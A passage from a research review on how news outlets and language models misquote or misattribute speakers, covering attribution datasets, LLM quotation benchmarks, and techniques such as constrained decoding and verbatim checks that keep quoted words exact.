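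About half the labels came from an older dataset, and Pareti didn't correct its known errors, which include marking quotations as ending too early. This is a problem if the data is used to teach a model where quotations end.

PARC also missed many attributions. In *An Attribution Relations Corpus for Political News*, Newell, Margolin and Ruths had their own annotators relabel 56 PARC articles and estimated that PARC had caught only about 42% of the attributions. They were judging a rival dataset, but they checked some of the disagreements by hand. Of 51 apparent omissions in four articles, they found that 43 were real, three were their own annotators' mistakes and five were mismatches.

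Newell and colleagues' dataset, PolNeAR, has 1,028 articles covering Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in the year before the 2016 election. The articles come from seven American publishers, ranging from The New York Times to Breitbart. After labelling about a third of them, Newell and colleagues estimated that the dataset contains about 24,000 attributions. Annotators' agreement on whether an attribution existed was 92%. Word by word, agreement was lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance). The annotators disagreed most about how much of a speaker's description to include, as in "Miller, a retired worker from a nuclear plant". Such descriptions often help readers judge how much weight to give the speaker's view.

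PolNeAR leaves out attributions inside other attributions. In "She said he plans to appeal", annotators label her statement but not his plan. Newell and colleagues reason that journalists are responsible for what they report, not for what their sources report. This makes sense for a study of journalism, but the rule would leave out the attribution to the Wall Street Journal in Trudeau's remark about the tariffs. Nested attributions made up a fifth of all attributions in the PARC articles where annotators looked for them.

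For *DirectQuote*, Zhang and Liu (2021) collected articles from 13 news sites and had crowd workers mark 10,279 direct quotations, with an inter-annotator agreement (alpha) of 0.81. They kept only quotations containing at least one full clause, so Trudeau's "very dumb" wouldn't qualify. They also accepted only individual people as speakers, so a statement from the European Parliament would have no speaker. These rules make the labels more consistent, but they exclude short partial quotations, such as the one in the Canadian Press headline on Trudeau, which may be especially easy to misquote.

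The paper contains some errors. It reports that 8,831 quotations have an identifiable speaker and 1,522 don't, but these add up to 74 more than the total number of quotations. It also makes a fairly harmless misattribution by listing The Star, the source of more than a third of the articles collected, as a Canadian newspaper, when the web address it gives belongs to a Malaysian one.

*Quotebank* (Vaucher, Spitz and colleagues, 2021) is far larger because software did the labelling. It contains 178 million quotations from 162 million English news articles published between 2008 and 2020. The labelling model picks each speaker without seeing the words of the quotation or the candidates' names, so it relies on the surrounding text and can't favour people it has often seen quoted. This should prevent it from crediting a famous person, such as Zelensky, with the words of a less famous one, such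 as Svyrydenko.

The model was right in 86.9% of test passages, including those where the correct answer was that no listed person had spoken. At that rate, more than 20 million quotations in the whole collection would have the wrong speaker, although combining evidence from several articles probably reduces errors for widely reported remarks. Crowd workers agreed moderately on the test labels, and when the researchers reviewed the model's 155 apparent errors, they attributed about a fifth to bad labels or text that wasn't a quotation.

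Quotebank also doesn't distinguish between people with the same name. In *Quote Erat Demonstrandum*, a poster about a search tool for Quotebank, Vuković, Arora and colleagues (2022) mention this problem along with messy web data, and call Quotebank's extraction "far-from-perfect".

A more serious problem for studying misquotation is that Quotebank treats every distinct wording as a separate quotation and gives it a single speaker. If two ministers read out the same line, Quotebank credits only one of them. If a newspaper alters a sentence, the altered version becomes another quotation. Barack Obama has about 1.5 million distinct quotations in the collection, or roughly 350 a day for nearly 12 years. Many are presumably fragments or variants of the same sentences, and the labels don't show which version he said.

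*FactAppeal* (Mor-Lan, Sheafer and Shenhav, 2025) has the most detailed labels for the occasion of a remark. It labels 3,226 sentences from news articles for the source and for whether the quotation is direct or indirect. It also labels who heard the statement, when and where, if the sentence mentions any of these. The high agreement scores for time (0.85) and recipient (1.00) mean little, because annotators marked only 15 words for time and 14 for the recipient in the sample used to test agreement.

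FactAppeal also labels sources only when a writer cites them to support a factual claim. If an article reports Elon Musk's prediction that his rocket will land on Mars, FactAppeal doesn't label him as a source, because the news is that he said it. Much political speech consists of promises, predictions and value judgements like Trudeau's, and FactAppeal would probably not label the speaker for most of it.

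Most of this work is on English. Richard, Alonzo Canul and Portet (2024) labelled 1,676 French newswire texts for *FRACAS* because they found very little data in languages other than English. None of these collections pairs a quotation with its translation, so they can't be used to test for the double translation that Reuters warns about.

### A collection that includes the speech

*RA-MTR* (2025), a paper on finding inspirational quotes, describes an older dataset, QUOTUS, that matches quotations in news articles to transcripts of what the US president said. For each quotation, QUOTUS gives the wording in the article, its position in the transcript, and the article's title, link and time of publication.

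A researcher could use these pairs to measure how newspapers change a president's words and what they leave out. But QUOTUS provides links to the articles rather than their full text, and some links no longer work. *RA-MTR* recovered 10,114 articles and found only 2,698 of the quotations in them. The approach is also hard to extend to other speakers, because few people's words are transcribed as thoroughly as a president's.

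### The contextomized-quotes dataset

Only one of these datasets has labels for whether a quotation distorts the speaker's meaning. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, compared quotations in Korean headlines with the articles underneath.

The researchers started with about 400,000 stories from Naver, a South Korean news portal, each with at least one direct quotation in the headline and one in the body. Software identified the quotations by their punctuation. The researchers drew 2,000 articles at random and dropped those whose body contained the headline quotation word for word, which left 1,600. For each of these, a labeller decided whether any quotation in the body had the same meaning as the one in the headline.

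If one did, the headline quotation was "modified", which covers corrected grammar, synonyms and cuts that don't change the meaning. If the meaning had changed, it was "contextomized". In one contextomized example, a financial expert said that a country that neglects its fiscal health "may end up like Greece". The headline quoted the expert as saying, "A debt crisis, like Greece, is on the horizon." This turned a conditional warning into a prediction and, according to Song and colleagues, a general point into an attack on the government. In an example of a modified quotation, someone asked people to avoid unnecessary gatherings, appointments and outings, and the headline mentioned only the gatherings.

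A specialist in mass communication wrote the guidelines, and two journalism students did the labelling, though the paper's introduction mentions three labellers. The students practised for two weeks, in eight rounds, and discussed every disagreement until their agreement reached an alpha of 0.93 on 200 articles. They then split the remaining articles between them, so most labels reflect only one student's judgement. Two other people using the same guidelines might agree less often, because these students had learned each other's judgements during practice.

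The final dataset has 814 contextomized quotations and 786 modified ones. If the 2,000 articles are a fair sample, about two in five headline quotations have no real match in the article itself. Song and colleagues don't offer this as an estimate of how common the practice is, and it may not hold outside South Korea.

Their definition of contextomy differs from the usual one. The Greece headline changed the expert's words as well as the meaning, so it is better described as an altered quotation. Dropping exact matches also removed many of the purest examples of context-stripping, in which every word is genuine. The researchers explain that a simple text search can detect exact matches. But a search can't show whether the matching words mislead, as Trudeau's "you're a very smart guy" would on its own. Some such cases may remain in the dataset, because a headline that used only part of a longer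 quotation wasn't an exact match.

The dataset's biggest limit is that it compares the headline with the article, not with what the person originally said. If a reporter misquotes a minister and the headline repeats the mistake, the two match. An article that used Frederick Price's "I live in a 25-room mansion" in both its headline and its text would also match, although he was playing a character. A headline might also quote a speech accurately, but if the article quotes a different part, the labeller would have to call the headline contextomized.

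Song and colleagues acknowledge that a match between a headline and its article doesn't prove a quotation is authentic. The detection model they trained on the dataset can therefore learn to spot headlines that misrepresent their articles, but it can't learn to tell whether the article itself misrepresents a speech.

### Tests of large language models

Tests from 2026 of language models also cover only parts of the problem. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could name a quotation's author. Its benchmark, AttriBench, has two sets of nearly 8,000 quotations each. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of one set and 22.6% of the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. At least six models scored below 10%.

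These low scores probably don't apply to quotations from presidents, because AttriBench includes many little-known authors and accuracy rose with fame. The models also had no web access, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for almost all of them. Newer models may do better.

The benchmark's most worrying finding is a racial and gender gap in how accurately models credit authors. The benchmark matches authors of different races by fame, using the number of Google results for their names, and one of its two sets also matches them by gender. In that set, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were still about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group. The number of search results is a rough measure of fame, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

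Berman and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the context of a quotation without mentioning its author. GPT-5.1 named nobody in 47% to 64% of cases, depending on the group. When the prompt included five quotations with their authors, including the quotation in question, the model failed to give the right name in only about 4% to 12% of cases. This second setup is closer to how an assistant with web search works, although that assistant must first find the right document.

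Models do far better when the text around the quotation contains the answer. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy at naming the speakers of lines in novels. Its model reads the surrounding pages and picks the speaker from the characters there, whereas AttriBench requires models to recognise a sentence from memory.

The best recent evidence on exact wording comes from medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines. They gave the models the relevant sections and told them to support every claim with a verbatim quotation. Software compared each quotation with the guideline, and then a language model judged whether the quotations fully supported the claim.

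| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Most of the larger models could copy text almost perfectly, but they often quoted too little of it. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1%. The sections had contained the evidence for these additional claims, but the model had chosen an excerpt that was too short or the wrong one. A model that did this with a politician's speech could quote the words exactly but omit the sentence that explained them.

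Their check for exact wording allows an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. That is reasonable for a guideline on blood pressure, but in a political speech the omission could reverse the speaker's meaning, for example by removing the word "not".

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tested models on real speech, but used only ten interviews with parents about their children's education plans. DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations matched the transcript 95.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for GPT-5.4, or 59.4% ignoring punctuation. The prompt called for concerns drawn from the parents' own words but did not state that quotations had to be exact. GPT-5.4 quoted almost perfectly in the medical test, where the instructions required exact quotations. The two tests also differed in language and task, but the contrast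 suggests that some misquotation comes from models' default behavior rather than a lack of ability.

Researchers have developed categories of scientific citation error that might also suit political quotations. *How Are Citations Wrong* (2026) separates changed numbers, reversed meanings, wrong names and claims broader than the evidence, among other errors. However, *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such fine categories are often hard to tell apart, and that datasets of citation errors commonly include only the abstract of the cited paper. This is like checking a quotation in a headline against the news article instead of the speech.

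### What each dataset records

| Dataset | Exact words | Speaker | Date | Original occasion | Surrounding passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARC 3.0 | As the newspaper printed them | As the article describes them | Sometimes, in the supplement | Sometimes, in the supplement | Whole article |
| PolNeAR | As the publisher printed them | As the article describes them | Of the article | No label | Whole article |
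| DirectQuote | As printed, full clauses only | A name or pronoun | Of the article | No label | Nearby text |
| Quotebank | As printed | A name chosen by software | Of the article | No label | A short stretch of text on each side |
| FactAppeal | As printed | As the sentence describes them | If the sentence gives it | If the sentence gives it | None |
| QUOTUS | As printed, with the matching place in the transcript | The US president | Of the article | Through the transcript | The transcript |
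| Contextomized quotes | As printed in the headline and the body | No label | No label | No label | The article, not the speech |
| AttriBench | As they appear in an existing collection | A name | No label | No label | None |

An article's date is usually close to the date of the remark it quotes. But a profile published in 2026 may quote a speech from 2012, and most of these datasets would give only the 2026 date.

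### What the scores measure

Suppose a test contains 100 quotations that an assistant has attributed to ministers. It names the right minister in 95, so its speaker accuracy is 95%. But in 15 of those 95 the wording is wrong, and in another 30 the wording is exact but missing context changes the meaning. That leaves 50 quotations with the right speaker, exact wording and enough context to preserve the meaning. Speaker accuracy can be this much higher because a nearby "the minister said" is enough to identify the speaker but doesn't show what question she was answering.

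Now suppose that software tries to find the 50 faulty quotations. It flags 40, of which 30 really are faulty. Its precision, the share of flagged quotations that are faulty, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of faulty quotations that it finds, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

Software that matches quotations to speakers can be right about most of the matches it returns and still miss most of those it should find. *Quootstrap* (Pavllo, Piccardi and West, 2018) reported 90% precision at 40% recall. For every 1,000 matches it should have found, the system would return about 444, of which 400 would be right. This may be enough for studying general patterns in the news, but not for finding everything a minister had said about schools.

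F1 scores also depend on what the labels cover. Zhang and Liu's best model scored 0.87 for finding quotations and their speakers, and Mor-Lan and colleagues' best scored 0.73 averaged across their 18 labels. Neither score measures whether newspapers quoted people accurately, because correctly labelling a misquotation still counts as a correct answer.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. About half the quotations in Song and colleagues' dataset are contextomized. If exactly half were faulty, software that caught 80% of the faulty quotations and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound ones would have a precision of 80%. If only 50 of 1,000 quotations were faulty, the same software would flag 40 of them and 190 sound ones. Its precision would fall to 17%, and an editor would have to check nearly six flagged quotations to find each faulty one.

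## Methods that keep the quoted words exact

Editors would have fewer false alarms to sort through if assistants copied quotations correctly. Developers can train a model to quote accurately, have software copy a passage that the model has chosen, or compare the model's quotations with the source text afterwards. These methods protect only the wording, so an exact quotation can still mislead.

Language models often fail to copy text exactly. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models contracts, scientific papers, program code and random strings of characters, and asked them to reproduce particular passages exactly. Three small open models succeeded 52% of the time on average. Sometimes they replaced a word or character partway through, and sometimes they continued past the end of the passage. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded only 56% of the time on the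 contracts.

These scores probably overstate how often a model would misquote a speech. The models also had to find the right clause, stop in the right place and fit the contract text into a structured data format, so a perfect copy that ran one sentence too long counted as a failure. In the medical test, most of the larger models copied almost perfectly when told to copy exactly.

When models copy text, they also tend to correct typos, change capital letters and even fix false statements, according to *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026). Fixing false statements is the worst of these for political quotations. If a minister misstates the unemployment rate and an assistant corrects the figure, readers can't see the mistake that made the remark newsworthy.

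Reasoning first can make copying errors worse. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) had five small open models look up values in a long list. The models did much worse when they first had to solve a maths problem to learn which entry to look up, although they usually got the maths right. Even when the researchers supplied the correct entry and the start of its text, the models often got the rest wrong.

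### Training a model to quote

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early attempt by DeepMind to train a model to support its answers with exact quotations. DeepMind built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite received pages from Google Search and wrote an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, with special markers around each part.

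The researchers first fine-tuned GopherCite on about 5,000 sample answers that human raters had approved. It then quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. Next, raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise GopherCite's scores from the reward model. GopherCite lost points if a quotation didn't match the source, apart from capitalization.

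Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote from memory, without retrieval. Their method, Quote-Tuning, scores an answer by how much of it also appears in Wikipedia:

score = 25-character sequences in the answer that appear in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character sequences in the answer

The researchers sampled several answers to each question and paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

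This score measures how much text is copied, not whether any one quotation is accurate. Suppose a 100-character quotation matches Wikipedia except for one five-letter word in the middle. It contains 76 sequences of 25 characters, and 47 of them still match, so the misquotation scores 62%. The model also copies without quotation marks. One sample answer repeats Wikipedia's wording that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar "won the award a record six times" as ordinary prose, which would count as an unmarked quotation under the BBC and EBU toolkit.

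SelfCite trains a model to cite the right sentences, and needs no human ratings. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate the reward from the model's own probabilities:

reward = log P(statement, given only the cited sentences) − log P(statement, given the document without them)

If an answer reports Sharon Graham's objection to pay cuts and cites her sentence, removing that sentence from the source should make the model much less likely to produce the statement, and keeping only that sentence should leave the statement likely. The model produces up to ten candidate citations for each statement, and training favours the ones with the highest reward. This doesn't correct the answer's wording, so a statement that misquoted Graham could still earn a high reward for citing the sentence it misquoted.

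*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes training models with separate rewards for correct answers, for citations that support them and for refusing when the documents don't contain the answer. Its "exact match" reward compares the answer with a reference answer, so it doesn't check whether a quotation matches its source.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained a model, CopyPasteLLM, to prefer answers made up largely of copied text. They tested it on FaithEval, which measures whether a model follows a document even when the document contradicts what the model learned in training. This ability also matters for quotation, because politicians sometimes say the opposite of what a model would predict.

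RecaLLM comes closer to what a quotation system needs. The model pauses its reasoning to copy a passage from the text, and software ensures that the copy is exact. Training teaches the model when to copy and which passage to choose. A fifth of the reward depends on format and the rest on both the answer and the copied passage, so a correct answer with an irrelevant passage receives only about 0.44 out of 1.

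| Method | Training data | Measured change | Does the training target exact wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | 33,242 rated pairs of answers | Raters found 61% of first answers to factual questions plausible and supported, up from 50% after fine-tuning alone | Partly, through the penalty |
| Quote-Tuning | 20,000 questions | Llama 2's score for text shared with Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 54.5% | It rewards more copying |
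| SelfCite | 2,000 questions with documents | The F1 score for citations rose from 73.8 to 77.9 | No, only the choice of citations |
| CopyPasteLLM | 365 examples | 92.8% correct on FaithEval, against 80.2% for the best rival method | It rewards more copying |
| RecaLLM | 1,795 annotated examples, then 20,000 tasks | Correct look-ups in long texts after reasoning rose from 7.5% to 86.3% | No, software enforces the wording |

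The gains measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the methods. GopherCite's gain is also uncertain because it comes from 115 questions, and each percentage has a margin of error of nearly eight points. Choosing the best of 32 answers from the model before Quote-Tuning gave a score of 50.4%, so most of Quote-Tuning's gain was available without that training, though each answer took much more computing.

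*When Copying Is Hard* provides the best evidence that training can teach exact copying. Fine-tuning raised the three small models' average from 52% to 91%. The models were apparently trained on the same kinds of text they were tested on, so they might do worse on a press conference. Even at 91%, a service with millions of users would produce many misquotations.

### Letting software copy the words

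A model can't garble a quotation if software copies the words directly from the source. In the simplest arrangement, the software numbers every sentence in the source text, the model replies with a number, and the software prints that sentence. If Graham's remark were sentence 12 of a BBC article, the model would write only "12", so it couldn't change "savage" to "drastic".

Sentence numbers are less useful for partial quotations. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) describes them as unsuitable for passages of arbitrary length. A model could instead give the positions of the first and last characters, but models count badly, and *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* calls such positions "informed guesses". Numbering every word would help, but it could break up the text so much that the model understands it less well.

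Constrained decoding lets the model write the quotation itself but blocks any token that wouldn't continue a passage in the source documents. Suppose the model opens a quotation and writes "our members". Software finds every place where those words occur in the documents and checks which word follows. In Graham's sentence the next word is "can't", so the software sets the probability of "cannot" to zero, unless "our members cannot" appears elsewhere in the documents. It repeats this for every token until the model closes the quotation.

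GopherCite used this technique whenever the model was inside a quotation, and RecaLLM uses a newer version. RecaLLM's designers, Whitecross and Rahimi, point out that the technique guarantees an exact copy but not a relevant one. RecaLLM can also copy from anything the model has already written, as well as from the source, so if the model misquoted Graham while reasoning, it could then copy the misquotation exactly. A newsroom would need to change this feature.

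Simple copying rules can also fail because they don't determine where a passage should end. In *When Copying Is Hard*, a rule that always copied the longest matching passage was right only 26% of the time, half the rate of the unaided models. The paper's method, CopyGen, estimates how much to copy, checks that text token by token with a small learned correction, and stops at the first token that fails. It raised the average accuracy from 52% to 70% and made the models about 15 times as fast. Fine-tuning alone was more accurate than CopyGen alone, and combining them raised accuracy to 95%.

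Developers who use a model through another company's API often can't control its decoding. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* therefore has the model try to copy a passage, then replaces that attempt with the most similar passage in the source.

Some companies offer services that copy quotations directly from the source. Anthropic has a feature that splits documents into sentences so that Claude can cite the ones that support its answer. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software extracts the cited text from the document, so the citation always points to a real passage. This is also cheaper than having Claude write out the quotation, because developers don't pay for the extracted text as output.

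The guarantee covers only the extracted text, not the sentences Claude writes around it. Claude could in principle put "drastic pay reductions" in quotation marks and attach a citation that correctly shows "savage pay cuts". Claude may also omit a citation, and Anthropic advises developers who extract particular fields from a document to check that each field has one.

The safest design would put quotation marks only around text that software has copied from a source. Matt Yeung called this approach "Deterministic Quoting" in April 2024, and Willison wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic's feature handles the difficult parts. Developers still have to find the right documents.

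### Checking a quotation after the model writes it

Many assistants write quotations without such safeguards, so their output needs a check before users see it. A verbatim check could work like this:

1. Extract each passage in quotation marks, with the named speaker and the cited source.
2. Normalise both texts so that curly quotation marks, double spaces and an initial capital don't count as differences. Leave words, numbers and other punctuation alone.
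3. Search the source text for the whole quotation. If it is there, accept the wording.
4. If not, find the most similar passage, align the two word by word and list the changes.
5. If that passage is clearly what the model was quoting, substitute its exact words. If the source supports the point but no single passage matches, write a paraphrase from the source. If nothing supports it, remove the claim.

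Software that ignored all punctuation at step 2 would treat "No, taxes will rise" and "No taxes will rise" as the same sentence. The search that Eugene Volokh proposes, partly for reasons of legal liability, would stop after step 3.

Perplexity's quotation from Graham, in the EBU study, shows how the later steps work. A search of the BBC article for the full sentence as Perplexity quoted it finds no match. Her original sentence begins "The bottom line is that", which Perplexity left out. The rest of the two sentences aligns as follows.

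| Perplexity's version | The BBC's source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Our members | our members | Same |
| cannot withstand | can't afford to have | Changed |
| drastic | savage | Changed |
| pay | pay | Same |
| reductions | cuts | Changed |
| of up to £8,000 | of up to £8,000 | Same |
| without any compensation | with no mitigation | Changed |

The longest run of words the two versions share is "of up to £8,000", which couldn't identify the sentence on its own because any report on the strike might mention that figure. But "our members" and "pay" also appear in the same order, and the article attributes the sentence to Graham, so this is almost certainly the remark that Perplexity distorted.

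The software can therefore correct the answer to read that Graham said Unite's members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". A paraphrase would need to be written from the BBC's text. Removing the quotation marks from Perplexity's sentence wouldn't be enough, because "compensation" suggests money, while "mitigation" could cover other kinds of help.

The same answer quoted Unite as calling the proposals an "assault on wages and working conditions". The BBC couldn't find those words in the cited sources or anywhere else. If the software finds no similar passage to align with the quotation, it should remove the quotation. It could keep the point as a paraphrase only if the source showed Unite making it.

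A similarity score can help to find the original passage, but it shouldn't decide whether a quotation is acceptable. Half the words in Perplexity's version of Graham's sentence match the original. In its altered version of a European Parliament statement, 17 of 19 words (89%) appear unchanged in the EBU's English translation. A system that accepted anything above 80% would reject the Graham quotation but accept the European Parliament one, even though its changes turned a principle into a finding against Türkiye. Any changed word should therefore trigger a correction.

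### When the source text is missing or unreliable

Translated quotations always fail a word-for-word comparison with the original language. For example, Gemini's answer to ZDF included the claim that people call Viktor Orbán "Brückenkopf Putins in der EU" ("Putin's bridgehead in the EU"). Software searching German articles for the English phrase would find nothing, whether or not the quotation was real. An assistant should keep the original words, check those, and label its own version as a translation. Someone who knows both languages, or a second model, still has to judge the translation. If the original is unavailable, the best option is to follow Reuters' advice and use reported speech.

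A transcript can also be wrong. If speech-recognition software transcribes "can't" as "can", an exact copy of the transcript passes the check but reverses the speaker's meaning. The assistant could link each quotation to its place in the recording, and a journalist should listen before publishing anything surprising or damaging. Occasionally a model will correct an obvious typing error in a transcript and come closer to what the person said. A strict check would still flag the change, which seems right, since models also "correct" things that weren't mistakes.

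Two people can honestly transcribe the same remark differently, as AP and Reuters did with the minister's remark about the bridge. If no recording shows which version is right, the assistant should take the whole quotation from one named source. A check against several sources must also find the whole quotation in one of them, because matching each half separately could let through a mix of two versions.

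When a quotation contains an ellipsis, software can split it there, look for each piece in the same passage and check that the pieces appear in the right order. It should also show a reviewer the omitted words, in case they include a "not" or an "unless". One of the handwritten examples for GopherCite quotes an encyclopedia as writing "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". The first three words open one sentence, and the rest comes from a later sentence that begins "This statement". The result is accurate, but the same kind of edit to a speech could pass the order check and still create a claim that the speaker never made. A sensible rule would allow cuts within a sentence and send any that span sentences to a person.

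A newspaper may itself have misquoted the speaker. From 14 April to 1 May 2026, a check against The New York Times would have accepted the false Poilievre quotation because the published article contained it word for word. The false Shambaugh quotations would still match Creative Collaboration's copy of the withdrawn Ars Technica article. The assistant should therefore trace a remark to the speech or post where it was made. If it can't, it should write "as quoted by The New York Times" and not imply that it has confirmed the words.

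When a model quotes from memory, there is no source text to check the quote against. Quote-Tuning includes a fast test of whether words appear in Wikipedia, but a match wouldn't show who said them, and most political remarks never appear there. The system could instead search for a transcript after the model drafts its answer, then check the quote against it as usual. If it finds no transcript, it should paraphrase, as the Canadian Press tells reporters to do when they have no recording.

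### What strictness costs

Answers made only of copied sentences can be awkward to read. Long and colleagues compared three ways of building an answer from source text. The strictest allowed the model only to select and reorder sentences. Another allowed it to add short linking phrases. The third used one prompt to write the answer and another to review it and request revisions until enough of the text was copied.

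With DeepSeek-V3, the strict version had the highest average score for faithfulness to the source, 91.0, but the least fluent text. Adding linking phrases made the text more fluent but lowered faithfulness to 80.5. Repeated revision produced the most fluent text of the three and scored 88.9 for faithfulness, but it takes more time and computing. The fluency score measures how predictable the text is to a language model, not what readers think of it. With the smaller Mistral model, linking phrases raised faithfulness slightly and made the text less fluent.

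These results suggest that software should copy the quotations while the model writes the sentences around them in its own words. Spoken sentences are often long and repetitive, and readers rarely need every word. For example, Graham's "The bottom line is that" adds little.

Stricter methods can also leave more questions unanswered. When Menick and colleagues let GopherCite decline the 30% of questions on which its answers scored worst, the share of plausible, supported answers rose from 80% to over 90% for factual questions, and from 67% to over 80% for questions that needed an explanation. Quote-Tuning had a smaller effect. On a test of common misconceptions, the share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, and the trained model seemed more inclined to decline to answer.

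A verbatim check needn't reduce coverage much, because an assistant that can't confirm the wording can usually still paraphrase. But paraphrases contain errors too, and a word search can't find them. Finding them requires an entailment test, which checks whether the source supports the paraphrase and sometimes gives the wrong result. A paraphrase also doesn't help a user who asked for a minister's exact words, so the assistant should say that it couldn't confirm the wording and link to the recording if there is one.

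## Methods that keep the speaker, the date and the context

An exact quotation can still have the wrong speaker or date, or lack the sentence that explains it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested answers made up mostly of exact quotations. Very few of the citations failed to support the answer, and in every one that failed, the words were taken out of context.

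The researchers tested seven systems on 480 questions, from a plain list of source passages to Google's Gemini. The questions included ordinary Google searches, requests for medical advice and puzzles that required facts from several sources. For the quoting system, GPT-4 wrote each answer ten times, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words were quoted. Software matched the quotations to their sources word for word, and paid annotators judged whether each citation supported at least one claim in its sentence.

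| System | Citations sampled | Failed to support the sentence | Failed because of lost context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotations | 1,383 | 3 | 3 |
| Quotations reworded and shortened | 998 | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-4, with sources found afterwards | 193 | 34 | 5 |
| Gemini | 244 | 28 | 1 |

This result is partly due to the design, since word-for-word matching had already ruled out altered quotations. The rate of three in 1,383 probably doesn't apply to politicians, because the questions were mostly about facts, and a sentence from an encyclopedia depends less on its context than an answer at a press conference does. In one of the failures, the system answered a question by quoting a statement about property rights in India from a quiz that asked students whether the statement was correct.

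The quoting system also left some sentences uncited, and annotators found its answers less useful than the shortened ones. But the quotations were much quicker to check. Rewording them without leaving anything out increased checking time by more than 40%.

### Linking a quotation to its speaker

A news article may introduce one quotation with "the minister said", the next with "she added" and a third with nothing. Software usually finds the words that refer to the speaker and then works out who that is. *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (2022) illustrates the second step with the first line of dialogue in *Pride and Prejudice*, which Austen attributes to "his lady". A reader has to infer that she is addressing Mr Bennet and is therefore Mrs Bennet, whom Austen doesn't name until the next chapter.

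The person a job title refers to also depends on the date. In a Canadian news archive, "the prime minister" means Justin Trudeau in an article from 4 March 2025 and Mark Carney in one from April 2026.

Michel and colleagues tested their system for identifying speakers on more than 35,000 quotations from 22 novels. It identified 99.3% of speakers correctly when the author named them beside the quotation, 95.5% when the author used a pronoun or description, and 89.3% when the author didn't introduce them. The system considers all the quotations in a long stretch of text together, which helps it follow a conversation. But it had a list of each novel's characters, which a news system lacks. Official transcripts avoid most of the difficulty of identifying speakers because they name the speaker at the start of each turn.

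Language models are better at identifying what a writer claims than what the writer reports others as claiming. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested whether models could tell who presents an event as true. In their example, "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the writer claims that the company made the statement, but only the company claims that it is phasing out the routers. The best F1 score was 78.9 out of 100 for the writer's claims, but only 25.3 for claims by the people and organisations in the text.

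The best model made 326 errors on that second task. In 123 of them it got the source wrong, often by treating someone else's claim as the writer's own. An assistant that made this mistake would drop the attribution. The test was strict, since models had to match the source, the event and the degree of certainty exactly. All the models were from early 2025 or before. A database with one field for the speaker also can't record that Trudeau was citing the Wall Street Journal, so databases should store the whole chain of sources.

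Models also leave out who said what when they summarise conversations. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, had annotators check 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 had written of chats between a person and an AI assistant. In 20.8% of the summaries, the model presented a speaker's claim as fact. These chats had only two speakers, so attributing statements correctly would probably be harder in a parliamentary debate.

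In meetings, speech-recognition software can credit words to the wrong person before a language model reads the transcript. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes software attaching one person's short remark to someone else's longer turn. A language model can sometimes compensate for wrong speaker labels when it writes a summary, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025). That is useful for minutes but risky for quotations, because a plausible guess doesn't establish who spoke.

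A model may also leave out a name it has been given. When Berman and colleagues put the author's name in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to give the right name in at most 3% of cases. Llama 4 Maverick failed in 15% to 32%, depending on the authors' race and gender. The simplest fix is for software to print the stored name beside every quotation.

Common automatic scores barely drop when a summary swaps two speakers' opinions. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) made up a debate in which John supports spending more on doughnuts and Paul opposes it. BERTScore, a widely used score, gave 0.79 to a faithful summary, 0.72 to one that swapped their opinions, and only 0.62 to a legitimate paraphrase.

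The researchers then had a model extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared that with the speaker's own words. The swapped version's score fell to 0.50, while the paraphrase scored 0.56. This test is better, but the gap is still too small to judge from the score alone whether a summary is safe to publish.

### The day of speaking and the day of publication

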